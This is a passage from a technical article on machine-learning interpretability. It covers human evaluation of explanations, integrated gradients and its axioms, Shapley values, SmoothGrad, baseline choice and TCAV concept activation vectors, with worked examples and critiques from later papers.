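| Concepts written out instead of defined separately | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |

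New concepts slowed people the most. In the 2019 experiments, they added around 20 seconds in total, compared with around 10 for greater length, and the effect of length was statistically significant in only one of the two domains. Repetition had no significant effect in those experiments. People answered faster when the rules spelled out each concept than when concepts were defined separately, although the researchers had expected the opposite. This was possibly because people could find the answer in one long line instead of two short ones.

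Complexity had much less effect on errors. In 2018, accuracy fell slightly as explanations grew longer, but in the medical version it rose slightly with more new concepts. In 2019, no type of complexity had a significant effect. Participants made more errors on counterfactual questions than on simulation questions. The researchers had told them to put accuracy before speed, so they probably responded to difficulty by taking longer. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer report on the same experiments, describes pilot studies in which time pressure made people much less accurate.

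These results come from people who were already fairly good at following logical rules. In 2019, the researchers excluded 533 of the 900 recruits, nearly all for failing practice questions. The concepts were also invented, so the delays may not apply to a concept people already know, such as "striped". Lage and colleagues suggested testing the effect of familiarity next.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) included people directly in the search for a model. Their algorithm finds accurate, interpretable models with as few user studies as possible. The results suggested that people prefer different proxies on different datasets. If so, researchers cannot assume that a proxy validated on one dataset will suit another.

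### Objections

Lipton argued that interpretability covers several concepts. A model can be transparent because a person can step through its whole calculation, because each part has an intuitive meaning or because its training procedure is well understood. These properties can conflict. Researchers understand how a linear model trains, but nobody can work through one with thousands of inputs in a reasonable time. Post hoc explanations provide another kind of information, often without revealing how the model works. Lipton concluded that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should specify a definition. Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 definition is too broad to meet this requirement alone, although matching each claim to a test makes the claim more precise.

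More seriously, people can understand an explanation that is false. Lipton warned that developers who optimize explanations to satisfy people may produce plausible but misleading ones. He compared this to officials attributing discriminatory admissions decisions to "leadership". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* likewise distinguishes an explanation's readability and plausibility from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects what the model computes. Asking people which explanation they prefer rewards plausibility. Forward simulation is a better test if participants have to predict a real model's outputs, because a false explanation should then lead to wrong predictions. The alien experiments could not test faithfulness because there was no model behind the rules.

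Researchers also disagree about whether people's opinions can replace measurements of their performance. Lage and colleagues found that ratings of difficulty largely followed response times, which suggests that questionnaires might be enough. But they noted that Mechanical Turk workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly, so the workers may simply like quick questions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, warned against relying on either simplified tasks or opinions. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), explanations that people could act on significantly improved their performance, but survey answers did not differ significantly between these explanations, empty ones and none at all.

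### How often researchers test with people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, tested explanations with people. This is probably an underestimate, because the search missed papers that describe such tests only in the main text. Suh and colleagues point out that even ten times as many would be only 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five included an evaluation with users.

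Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three major machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found user studies in 11% of the papers and claims of faithfulness testing in 56%. These figures are approximate, since the researchers checked only 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88% of those. Still, tests with people appear to be uncommon in machine learning research. They are more common in research on human-computer interaction, and *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 user studies.

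The quality of these tests is also uneven. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of the 128 papers did not report the number of participants, and that many simply asked people whether a method was explainable. In healthcare, the average study had 34.5 users, according to *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025). Most researchers there wrote their own questionnaires and almost never reused earlier questions, so their results are hard to compare.

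Moshkovitz and colleagues also found that researchers still treat the three levels as "silos", optimizing automatic scores without checking whether better scores help anyone do a task. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose validating each automatic score against people's performance on a specific task, one of the connections Doshi-Velez and Kim called for in 2017. Kim and other colleagues later proved limits on what feature attribution can reveal, and gave the related advice to define the end-task first.

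## Integrated gradients, 2017

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a deep network's prediction, so attribution methods are hard to test. Sundararajan and colleagues considered removing the pixels with the highest attributions and measuring how far the class score falls. But the altered photographs look unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may lower the score. They also considered measuring how much of the attribution lies within a box around the object, but the surroundings, such as the leaf under a butterfly, may also help a network identify the object. They therefore started from axioms, properties they thought every attribution method should have, and designed integrated gradients to satisfy them.

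The paper does not name its authors' team within Google, but the code repository of Dhamdhere, Mudrakarta and colleagues lists Ankur Taly under Google Brain and Mukund Sundararajan under Google, and omits Qiqi Yan. O'Reilly's *Ankur Taly* (2019), a conference biography, also describes Taly as a former staff research scientist at Brain. Integrated gradients was therefore Google research with at least one author who worked at Brain, but it was not clearly a Brain project.

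### Saturation

A gradient can be zero because the output has already levelled off, a problem known as saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output of a function with one input, x, rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the derivative is 0, so the gradient attributes none of the output to x, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

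Image classifiers can behave in the same way. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article in Distill, plots a classifier's output as a photograph gradually brightens from black. The score for the correct class rises early and then barely changes, so the gradient at full brightness reflects little of the rise.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole route from a baseline x′ to the input x. The attribution to feature i is

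IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a black baseline, α = 0.3 is the photograph at 30% of its brightness. In the example, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the route from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the full rise in the output.

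The method also corrects the earlier estimate for photograph B, whose activations were (2, 3). The estimated contributions, 4 and −9, add up to −5, but the logit is −2. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0), where the logit is 0. The second neuron's derivative is 0 for the first third of the route and −3 after that, so the average derivative is −2 and the neuron contributes 3 × −2 = −6. The first neuron still contributes 4, so the total is now −2, equal to the logit.

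### The axioms

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero attribution |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the output gets zero |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′) |
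| Linearity | The attributions for aF + bG are a times those for F plus b times those for G |
| Symmetry preservation | If swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions |

Gradients fail the sensitivity axiom because a network's output can saturate, leaving flat regions where the gradient is zero. Two rival methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, avoid this problem by comparing the input with a baseline in large steps. However, they pass credit back through the network one layer at a time, so their results can depend on how the network arranges its calculation.

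*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows the problem with Deep SHAP, a related layer-by-layer method. Suppose a network multiplies three inputs, all equal to 1, and the baseline is all zeros. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, Deep SHAP's attributions to x₁, x₂ and x₃ are ¼, ¼ and ½. If it multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, they are ½, ¼ and ¼, although the function is the same. Integrated gradients gives ⅓ to each input in both cases, because it uses derivatives, which depend only on the function.

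Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)), so that g(0) is the output at the baseline and g(1) the output at the input. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ.

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions, so the two are equal.

ReLU networks have kinks where the derivative does not exist, and the original paper's completeness theorem assumed only that F is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this assumption is too weak. Cantor's staircase satisfies it, but completeness fails because the function climbs from 0 to 1 with a derivative of zero almost everywhere. They prove completeness for functions of limited steepness that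 are differentiable at almost every point of the path. This covers common networks unless the path runs along a kink, as it does for max(x₁, x₂) when the two inputs stay equal.

In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Because of completeness, the attributions should add up to F(x) − F(x′), so developers can check the total and use more steps if it is far off. In the saturation example, 10 steps give 0.8 and 100 steps give 0.98, counting the derivative at the kink as zero.

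### Is the method unique?

Any path from the baseline to the input gives an attribution method that satisfies completeness. For F = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the straight line attributes ½ to each feature. A path that raises x₁ to 1 before raising x₂ attributes the full 1 to x₂, because x₁ has no effect while x₂ is zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that an average over several paths can also satisfy all the axioms, and did not claim that integrated gradients is the only method that does.

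Both claims were false as stated. Lerma and Lucas noticed that symmetry restricts the path only when two features have the same starting value and the same ending value, so a method can use a straight line in those cases and a curve in all others and still preserve symmetry. They called their counterexample artificial and saw no reason to abandon straight lines.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found a larger gap in the claim about path methods. The original paper had borrowed the result from economics, where the function is the cost of a project and each feature is one participant's demand. Higher demand never lowers the cost, and nobody pays a negative share, but a network's output can fall as a feature increases. Without the economic restrictions, attributions along paths that double back also satisfy the axioms. For F = x₁x₂,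 one such path goes from (0, 0) around the square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), returns to (0, 0), and then goes straight to (1, 1). It gives x₁ an attribution of −½ and x₂ one of 1½, although increasing x₁ never lowers the output.

Lundstrom and colleagues excluded such cases with another axiom. If moving features from the baseline toward the input never lowers the output, no attribution may be negative. For smooth functions, the remaining methods are exactly those that average over paths on which no feature reverses direction. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) then proved corrected versions of the uniqueness claim. According to one, among methods based on a single path of this kind, only integrated gradients both preserves symmetry and gives the same result when a feature changes units, for example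 from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

The corrected mathematics is therefore sound, but it shows only which method follows from a chosen list of axioms. Kim and other colleagues later proved that completeness and linearity do not guarantee that attributions reliably indicate how a model behaves.

### Shapley values and SHAP

The best-known alternative comes from game theory. The Shapley value divides a payoff among players by adding them one at a time, crediting each with the change in the total and averaging over all possible orders. With n features as the players, the attribution to feature i is

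φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. In the version that Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley, absent features take their baseline values. The table compares it with integrated gradients for a baseline of (0, 0).

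| Function | Input | Integrated gradients | Baseline Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(x₁, x₂) | (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| (x₁ + x₂)³ | (5, 1) | 180 and 36 | 170 and 46 |

For the minimum, integrated gradients credits only the smaller input, which limits the output throughout. The Shapley value credits both, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. For the cube, integrated gradients divides the credit in the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs.

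Integrated gradients is closely related to the Shapley value. If each feature is a dimension of a box, integrated gradients follows the diagonal from one corner to the opposite one, while the Shapley value averages over routes along the edges. If the function is smooth, splitting each feature into ever smaller slices and applying the Shapley value to the slices gives integrated gradients in the limit.

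Following the edges takes a lot of computation. The pixels of a 100 by 100 image can be ordered in 10,000! ways, and each order takes 10,000 runs of the network. The edge routes also pass through odd mixtures of photograph and black pixels, whereas the diagonal contains only darker copies of the photograph.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, which handles absent features by defining v(S) as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S. They showed that six existing methods, including DeepLIFT, have the same additive form, and argued that only Shapley values combine three desirable properties within that form. Shapley values are difficult to calculate exactly, so their Kernel SHAP method estimates them with a weighted linear regression on samples in which some features are missing. It works with any model,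 including those without gradients.

Sundararajan and Najmi objected that the expected output depends on the data as well as the model. Suppose a model computes y² and ignores x, and the value x = 5 occurs in the data only together with y = 5. Learning that x is 5 then reveals y, so x gets half of the credit. An auditor checking whether a model uses a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude that it does. More generally, uniqueness theorems for the Shapley value apply once v is fixed, but researchers can define v in many ways that give very different results.

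### SmoothGrad

Saturation is not the only problem with gradients, as gradient maps also look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, changed a photograph so slightly that people could not see the difference, and found that the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated sharply. They therefore proposed averaging the maps of many noisy copies of the photograph:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ M(x + εₖ), for k = 1 to n,

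where M(x) is the ordinary gradient map and each εₖ is fresh Gaussian noise. They recommended noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. The same averaging works with integrated gradients. The paper gives "Google Inc." for all five authors, three of whom, Kim, Viégas and Wattenberg, worked at Brain.

Smilkov and colleagues relied on visual inspection of 200 photographs to judge that SmoothGrad highlighted objects more coherently than plain or integrated gradients. They admitted that the scattered pixels in an ordinary map might matter to the network's prediction, in which case smoothing would hide accurate information. *AdaptGrad* (2024) adds that some of the noisy copies SmoothGrad uses contain impossible pixel values, which introduce further noise into almost every map.

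Smilkov and colleagues also warned about multiplying gradients by pixel values, which is similar to multiplying by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) in integrated gradients. This can make a sharp edge in the photograph appear in the map even if the gradients contain no edge. Researchers later tested this concern with randomized networks.

### The baseline problem

The same factor is zero wherever the input equals the baseline. With a black baseline, black pixels get no credit, even if a network recognizes a blackbird by its black feathers. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, the map for a killer whale leaves out the animal's black parts. A white baseline would cause the same problem for white pixels. In medical data, with a baseline of zero, a blood sugar level of zero would get no credit for a prediction of high risk, even though that level would be fatal.

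Integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to any feature whose value matches the baseline. This is partly intentional, since the baseline represents the absence of a feature. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the choice of baseline useful. To explain a refused loan, a bank could pick a baseline with the applicant's own age but a different level of education. Age would then get zero attribution, and the explanation would cover only things the applicant can change. A photograph has no such obvious baseline, and researchers have tried several.

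| Baseline | Drawback |
|---|---|
| One colour, such as black | Pixels of that colour get no credit |
| The most different image possible | It contains a lot of information about the photograph |
| A blurred copy of the photograph | Smooth areas get little credit, because blurring barely changes them |
| Random noise | Some pixels match the baseline by chance, unless the program averages over many samples |
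| Many training photographs, averaged (expected gradients) | The calculation needs more samples |

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares these baselines by removing the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images. Training photographs and uniform random noise did better than most alternatives. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, so the result depends partly on how the test represents missing pixels. The article does not name a best baseline. Other researchers have changed the path instead, for example by gradually sharpening a blurred photograph.

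### From finding bugs to language models

Integrated gradients has helped people find errors in models. In the original paper, a network that classified questions treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions, which led the researchers to a flaw in the architecture. Sundararajan (2021), in *Using Attribution to Understand Deep Neural Networks*, described an undeployed cancer model that relied on doctors' barely visible pen marks on X-rays. These cases don't show how often the method misses errors.

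Researchers can also attribute an output to neurons inside a network. Lundstrom and colleagues tested this by removing neurons from an image classifier. In an early layer, removing the neurons with the highest attributions first quickly destroyed the classifier's accuracy, while removing those with the lowest first reduced accuracy less than removing neurons at random. In a layer near the output, the order made little difference.

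For language models, the inputs are embeddings, the vectors that represent words or parts of words. The 2017 paper used a baseline of zeros, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that this baseline works poorly for large language models. The shrunken embeddings between the baseline and the input are unlike any in training, and the gradients there are large enough to dominate the average. In one example, early words received so much credit that they obscured "Columbia", the word that mattered most.

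*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by using a model trained to fill in masked words. The model learns that a mask means "no information at this position", so the mask is a natural baseline. Ordinary models that predict the next word have no equivalent. Still, *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients the most reliable of several gradient methods for choosing which inputs to use in steering language and vision-language models.

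Other recent work applies the method to the internals of language models. *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to choose neurons to remove, and *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) uses it to study social bias. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) applies it with 64 steps to explain a single attention weight, which controls how much one position in the text draws on another.

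Researchers who need to score many internal parts often use a faster method called attribution patching. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that attribution patching is equivalent to integrated gradients with a single step. Using only one step can bring back saturation. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, it gives an attribution of 0.

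## Concept activation vectors (TCAV), 2017–2018

Feature attribution assigns importance to individual pixels or words, but people often want to know about things that no single pixel or word represents. In the slides for a 2018 talk, Kim and colleagues used a photograph that a network had classified as a cash machine. A saliency map does not directly show whether the person in the photograph mattered more than the paper, or whether the same is true for other cash machines.

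Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, measures how a model's score for a class responds to a concept the user chooses. Kim, Gilmer and three colleagues at Google Brain introduced it in a 2017 draft, *TCAV*. The revised paper, *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, has seven authors, a new scoring rule and several new experiments. Kim and colleagues presented it in July 2018 at ICML, a major machine learning conference.

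### Two vector spaces

The 2018 paper describes interpretation as a function g from one vector space, E_m, to another, E_h. E_m contains the model's states, and its coordinates are quantities such as pixel values and activations. E_h is the space people think in, and its coordinates are concepts they understand. Kim and colleagues use the term linear interpretability when g is linear. They do not expect g to be perfect, since it may fail for some model states and cannot cover every human concept.

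Nobody can list the coordinates of E_h, so this framing is closer to a metaphor than a theory. But the method needs only one concept at a time, which the user defines with examples, such as photographs of striped objects. A linear probe then finds a direction v for the concept, and the dot product of v with a layer's activations is one coordinate of g.

Kim and colleagues had four goals:

- **Accessibility:** the user needs little or no knowledge of machine learning.
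- **Customization:** the method works for any concept, including those that were never training labels.
- **Plug-in readiness:** nobody has to retrain or modify the model.
- **Global quantification:** a single number covers a whole class of inputs.

The draft compares earlier methods against a similar list of goals. Saliency maps do not let users choose a concept, and there is no clear way to turn their brightness into a measurement. DeepDream requires users to know what a neuron is and which ones to visualize. TCAV does not fully remove the need for technical knowledge either, because someone still has to choose a layer, and the score can depend on that choice.

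### From examples to a score

The user collects examples of the concept and a set of random examples for contrast. In the draft, Kim and colleagues used 30 to 500 pictures per concept. They took pictures of textures from an existing labelled collection and generated pictures of colours artificially.

A program then trains a linear probe to separate the two sets by their activations at the chosen layer. The concept activation vector (CAV) is perpendicular to the probe's boundary and points toward the concept examples.

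The next step uses photographs from the class under study, such as zebras, instead of the concept examples. For each photograph x, the program computes the directional derivative of the class logit along the CAV:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

where f and h are the lower and upper parts of the network and v is the CAV. Kim and colleagues call S(x) the conceptual sensitivity. If it is positive, moving the activations slightly toward "striped" raises the zebra logit. The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's inputs for which this happens:

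TCAV score = (number of inputs in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in the class).

Suppose the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), in a layer with two neurons, and there are four photographs of zebras.

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra logit | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | Yes |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | Yes |
| 3 | (1, −1) | −0.2 | No |
| 4 | (−1, 2) | 1.0 | Yes |

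Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. The score ignores the size of each sensitivity, so this does not mean that stripes account for 75% of the zebra logit. If the gradient for photograph 3 were (100, −100), its sensitivity would be −20 and the average sensitivity would fall from 0.55 to −4.4, but the score would still be 0.75. A concept that scores 0.9 therefore has a more consistent effect than one that scores 0.6, but not necessarily a larger one. Kim and colleagues note that other measures could take the size into account.

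In the draft, the researchers instead added the whole CAV to each photograph's activations and counted how often the probability of the class rose. They called this score "a bit ad-hoc", since the length of the vector can depend on how the classifier was trained. The sign of the derivative does not depend on that length, but the derivative describes only a very small step. For photograph A in the earlier two-neuron example, a small step along (0.6, 0.8) raises the logit, but a step of length 5 lowers it from 4 to −0.5.

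### Testing for significance

Any two sets of photographs produce a CAV, even if both are random. In the draft, a lace-like texture scored high for zebras, and so did many CAVs from two random sets. A random direction usually points slightly toward or away from whatever raises the zebra logit. If the gradients for different zebra photographs are similar, that slight tilt gives most of the sensitivities the same sign, and the score is near 1 or near 0. The score can also change a lot when the CAV changes a little. In the example above, turning the CAV by 16 degrees, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), makes all four sensitivities positive and raises the score from 0.75 to 1.

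Kim and colleagues therefore train many CAVs for each concept, typically 500, with the same concept examples but new random examples each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect when a concept has no consistent effect. For n runs, the test statistic is

t = (average score − 0.5) / (s / √n),

where s is the standard deviation of the scores. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold stricter when researchers test several hypotheses, and they report only results that pass. The test removed a high score for "dotted" with zebras, for example.

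Researchers do not always run the test in this form. The slides compare a concept's scores with those of random CAVs instead of with 0.5. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) did the same in *Explaining Explainability*, with 30 CAVs per concept. The average score of their random CAVs was often very close to 0.5, so the two tests should usually agree. The short example in Kim and colleagues' released code uses two random experiments, far fewer than 500.

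A result can be statistically significant even when the effect is weak. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, an average score of 0.53 gives t = 3.4. The test also cannot detect problems with the concept examples, because every run uses the same ones. If every striped photograph shows fabric, all 500 CAVs may partly represent fabric. Adding random examples to each run does not always stabilize the score. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found that the CAV stabilizes but sensitivities near zero can keep changing sign.

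### Relative CAVs

Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have CAVs that point in similar directions. To distinguish between them, the user can replace the random examples with examples of the other concept. The resulting relative CAV points from one concept toward the other. The user can also compare more than two concepts, for example by training a CAV for "striped" against a combined set of dotted and meshed pictures.

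Sensitivity to a relative CAV can differ in sign from sensitivity to an ordinary one. Suppose striped photographs have average activations of (3, 4), dotted ones (3, 1) and random ones (0, 0), and each CAV is simplified to the difference between two averages, scaled to length 1. The CAV for stripes against random photographs is then (0.6, 0.8), and the relative CAV for stripes against dots is (0, 1). If the gradient for a photograph is (2, −1), its sensitivity is 0.4 along the first vector and −1 along the second, so adding stripes raises the logit but replacing dots with stripes lowers it.

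The choice of contrast also affects what the vector represents. In the draft, Kim and colleagues sorted photographs by their similarity to a "striped" CAV trained against checkered and knitted pictures. The lowest-ranked photographs had checkered or knitted patterns, which a CAV trained against random photographs would not necessarily rank last.

### Checking what a CAV represents

Kim and colleagues first checked whether their linear classifiers could recognize the concepts in new pictures. Accuracy was high throughout the network for simple concepts such as colours, and rose in later layers for objects and people. Researchers later compared layers in the same way to study the chess program AlphaZero.

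They also sorted photographs by their similarity to a CAV. The corgi photographs closest to "striped" had a striped tube or vertical blinds in the background. The pictures of stripes closest to "CEO" were pinstripes, which resemble the fabric of a business suit. Users need no technical knowledge to run this check before they trust a score.

Finally, Kim and colleagues used feature visualization to make pictures that strongly activate a CAV. Some contained recognizable knitted textures and corgi faces. The pictures for "zebra" also contained textures like water, trees and grass, presumably from the backgrounds of the training photographs. Those for colours contained many unrelated textures. This did not surprise the researchers, since a direction can represent more than one concept.

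A classifier's high accuracy is weak evidence that its CAV represents the intended concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained classifiers on photographs that did not contain the concept but that an earlier classifier had wrongly labelled as containing it. These classifiers detected the concept with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary classifiers.

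### Results for GoogLeNet and Inception V3

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and a later Google network, Inception V3. The table lists concepts that scored high for a class and marks results from the draft.

| Class | Concept | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra | Striped | Matches common sense |
| Fire engine | Red | Matches common sense |
| Dogsled | Siberian husky | Matches common sense |
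| Dumbbell | Arms | Matches the arms in DeepDream's dumbbells |
| Apron | Female | Suggests sensitivity to gender |
| Cab (draft) | Yellow | Most of the training photographs show yellow cabs |
| Cucumber (draft) | Red | Some photographs include tomatoes or carrots |
| School bus (draft) | Baby | Some photographs show young children |

For the dumbbell test, the researchers collected only 30 pictures of each concept, and "arms" was not an ImageNet label. The test measured the association between dumbbells and arms that had earlier been observed with DeepDream. TCAV also supported another group's finding that networks associated table tennis balls with people of a particular race. The race concept had a stronger effect in layers close to the output, whereas textures such as stripes already affected the zebra logit in earlier layers.

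Most of these results match what people would expect, which is reassuring but a fairly easy test. The surprising ones are more useful because they led the researchers to look at the training photographs and find a likely cause. But the researchers did not edit the photographs, for example by removing the children from pictures of school buses, to see whether the predictions changed. The score for aprons is evidence that the logit responds to a "female" direction, but it does not measure how often the network fails to recognize an apron on a man.

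In an appendix, Kim and colleagues examined adversarial images that a network wrongly classified as zebras. The changes were barely visible in some images and obvious in others. The zebra logit's sensitivities to concepts were distributed differently for these images than for real zebras. This suggests that concept scores might help detect such attacks, but the researchers did not build a detector.

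### Captioned photographs

Nobody knows which concepts an ordinary classifier uses, so Kim and colleagues built a test for which they knew the approximate answer. They added a one-word caption to the bottom of photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks on versions of the data with different levels of noise in the captions. Without noise, every photograph of a cab had the caption "cab". With 30% noise, each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced by a random word.

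A network could learn to classify these pictures from the objects, the captions or both. To find out which, the researchers measured its accuracy on photographs without captions. The more the network relied on captions, the more its accuracy should fall. This test is only approximate, because removing the caption also makes the picture unlike those the network trained on.

They trained one CAV for each class's images and another for its captions, shuffling the pixels outside the caption for the latter. The TCAV scores closely followed accuracy on images without captions. For cabs, both this accuracy and the score for the image concept were high at every noise level. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable.

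This is the strongest evidence in the paper, since the researchers could compare the scores with something other than their own expectations. But the test was unusually easy, because the two concepts occupy separate parts of the picture and the researchers could create clean examples of each. Concepts such as "female" and "apron" overlap much more in photographs.

### Can people get the same answer from saliency maps?

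Kim and colleagues then asked 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge from saliency maps whether the image or the caption mattered more to a network. The workers rated the importance of each and their own confidence. The study used only the networks trained with 0% or 100% caption noise. Each worker saw maps for one network, made with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad for three classes.

The maps correctly conveyed which concept was more important 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In more than half the conditions, participants either saw no significant difference between the two concepts or chose the wrong one. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two methods conveyed the right answer, the other did not.

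This is strong evidence against using those maps for this particular question, but it is not a direct comparison with TCAV, because the participants never saw TCAV scores. The researchers compared the scores with accuracy themselves. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, that was a functionally-grounded evaluation, while the test of the saliency maps was human-grounded. A fairer comparison would give some participants the maps and others the scores. The people with scores would probably do well, because they could read the answer in words and numbers, but someone would have to choose the right concepts beforehand.

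### Diabetic retinopathy

The medical case used an existing network that grades diabetic retinopathy from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (most severe). The slides by Kim and colleagues give its accuracy as 85%. Ophthalmologists look for particular signs at each level, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) or scars from laser treatment. The researchers used these signs as concepts and discussed the results with a medical expert.

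At level 4, where the network was accurate, signs that doctors associate with that level scored high and others scored low. At level 1, the network was less accurate and often graded cases as level 2. One type of aneurysm had a fairly high score at level 1, even though doctors associate it with a more severe level. The doctor said she would like to tell the network to give this type of aneurysm less weight at level 1.

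The example shows how a specialist could use TCAV to find a possible cause of an error and describe it in medical terms. But the match between the score and the error is only suggestive, because the researchers did not correct the network's use of the sign and check whether the errors disappeared. TCAV itself provides no way to make that correction. The draft had proposed strengthening or weakening a concept by adding its CAV to a network's activations, or subtracting it, while the network runs, but left this for future work. The researchers also did not measure whether the scores helped doctors grade patients, so this was not an application-grounded evaluation.

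### What a TCAV score does not show

According to the slides, TCAV measures a concept's importance "if and only if your network learned about it". That claim is too strong, because a concept can score high when the network ignores it and low when the network uses it.

A high TCAV score can come from a different concept that often appears with the intended one. Goyal, Feder and colleagues, including Kim, showed this in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019). They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using data in which 90% of horizontal bars were red and 90% of vertical bars were green. Changing a bar's colour did not change the network's predictions, yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

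A network with two neurons shows how this might happen. Suppose the first neuron outputs 1 for vertical bars and 0 for horizontal ones, the second outputs 1 for green and 0 for red, and the "vertical" logit equals the first neuron's activation. If there are equal numbers of vertical and horizontal bars, the green bars have average activations of (0.9, 1) and the red bars (0.1, 0). The difference is (0.8, 1), or about (0.62, 0.78) when scaled to length 1, so the "green" vector has a large orientation component. The logit's gradient is (1, 0) for every picture, so the sensitivity is always 0.62 and the score is 1, although colour has no effect on the logit. A classifier that isolated colour perfectly would give the vector (0, 1) and a sensitivity of zero, but users cannot count on getting such a classifier when concepts are closely correlated.

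Nicolson and colleagues found the same problem in a network that recognized striped triangles. When triangles were the only red shapes in its training data, "red" also scored high, even though the network made no errors on striped triangles and probably did not use colour to identify them. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of the method, in which a concept's score includes the contributions of correlated concepts.

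Even when a CAV has the intended meaning, the score describes the effect of moving the activations directly. Painting stripes on a real object may change the activations in other ways too, so the logit for a photograph of it may not change as the score suggests. To establish a causal effect, researchers have to change the concept in the input, keep everything else the same and compare the predictions.

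Low scores are also ambiguous. The network may represent the concept in another layer, or along a curve or in separate regions that a single direction cannot capture. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) point out in *α-TCAV* that a concept with no effect on any input scores 0, the same as one that lowers the logit every time, because only positive sensitivities count.

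## Sanity checks for saliency maps, 2018–2024

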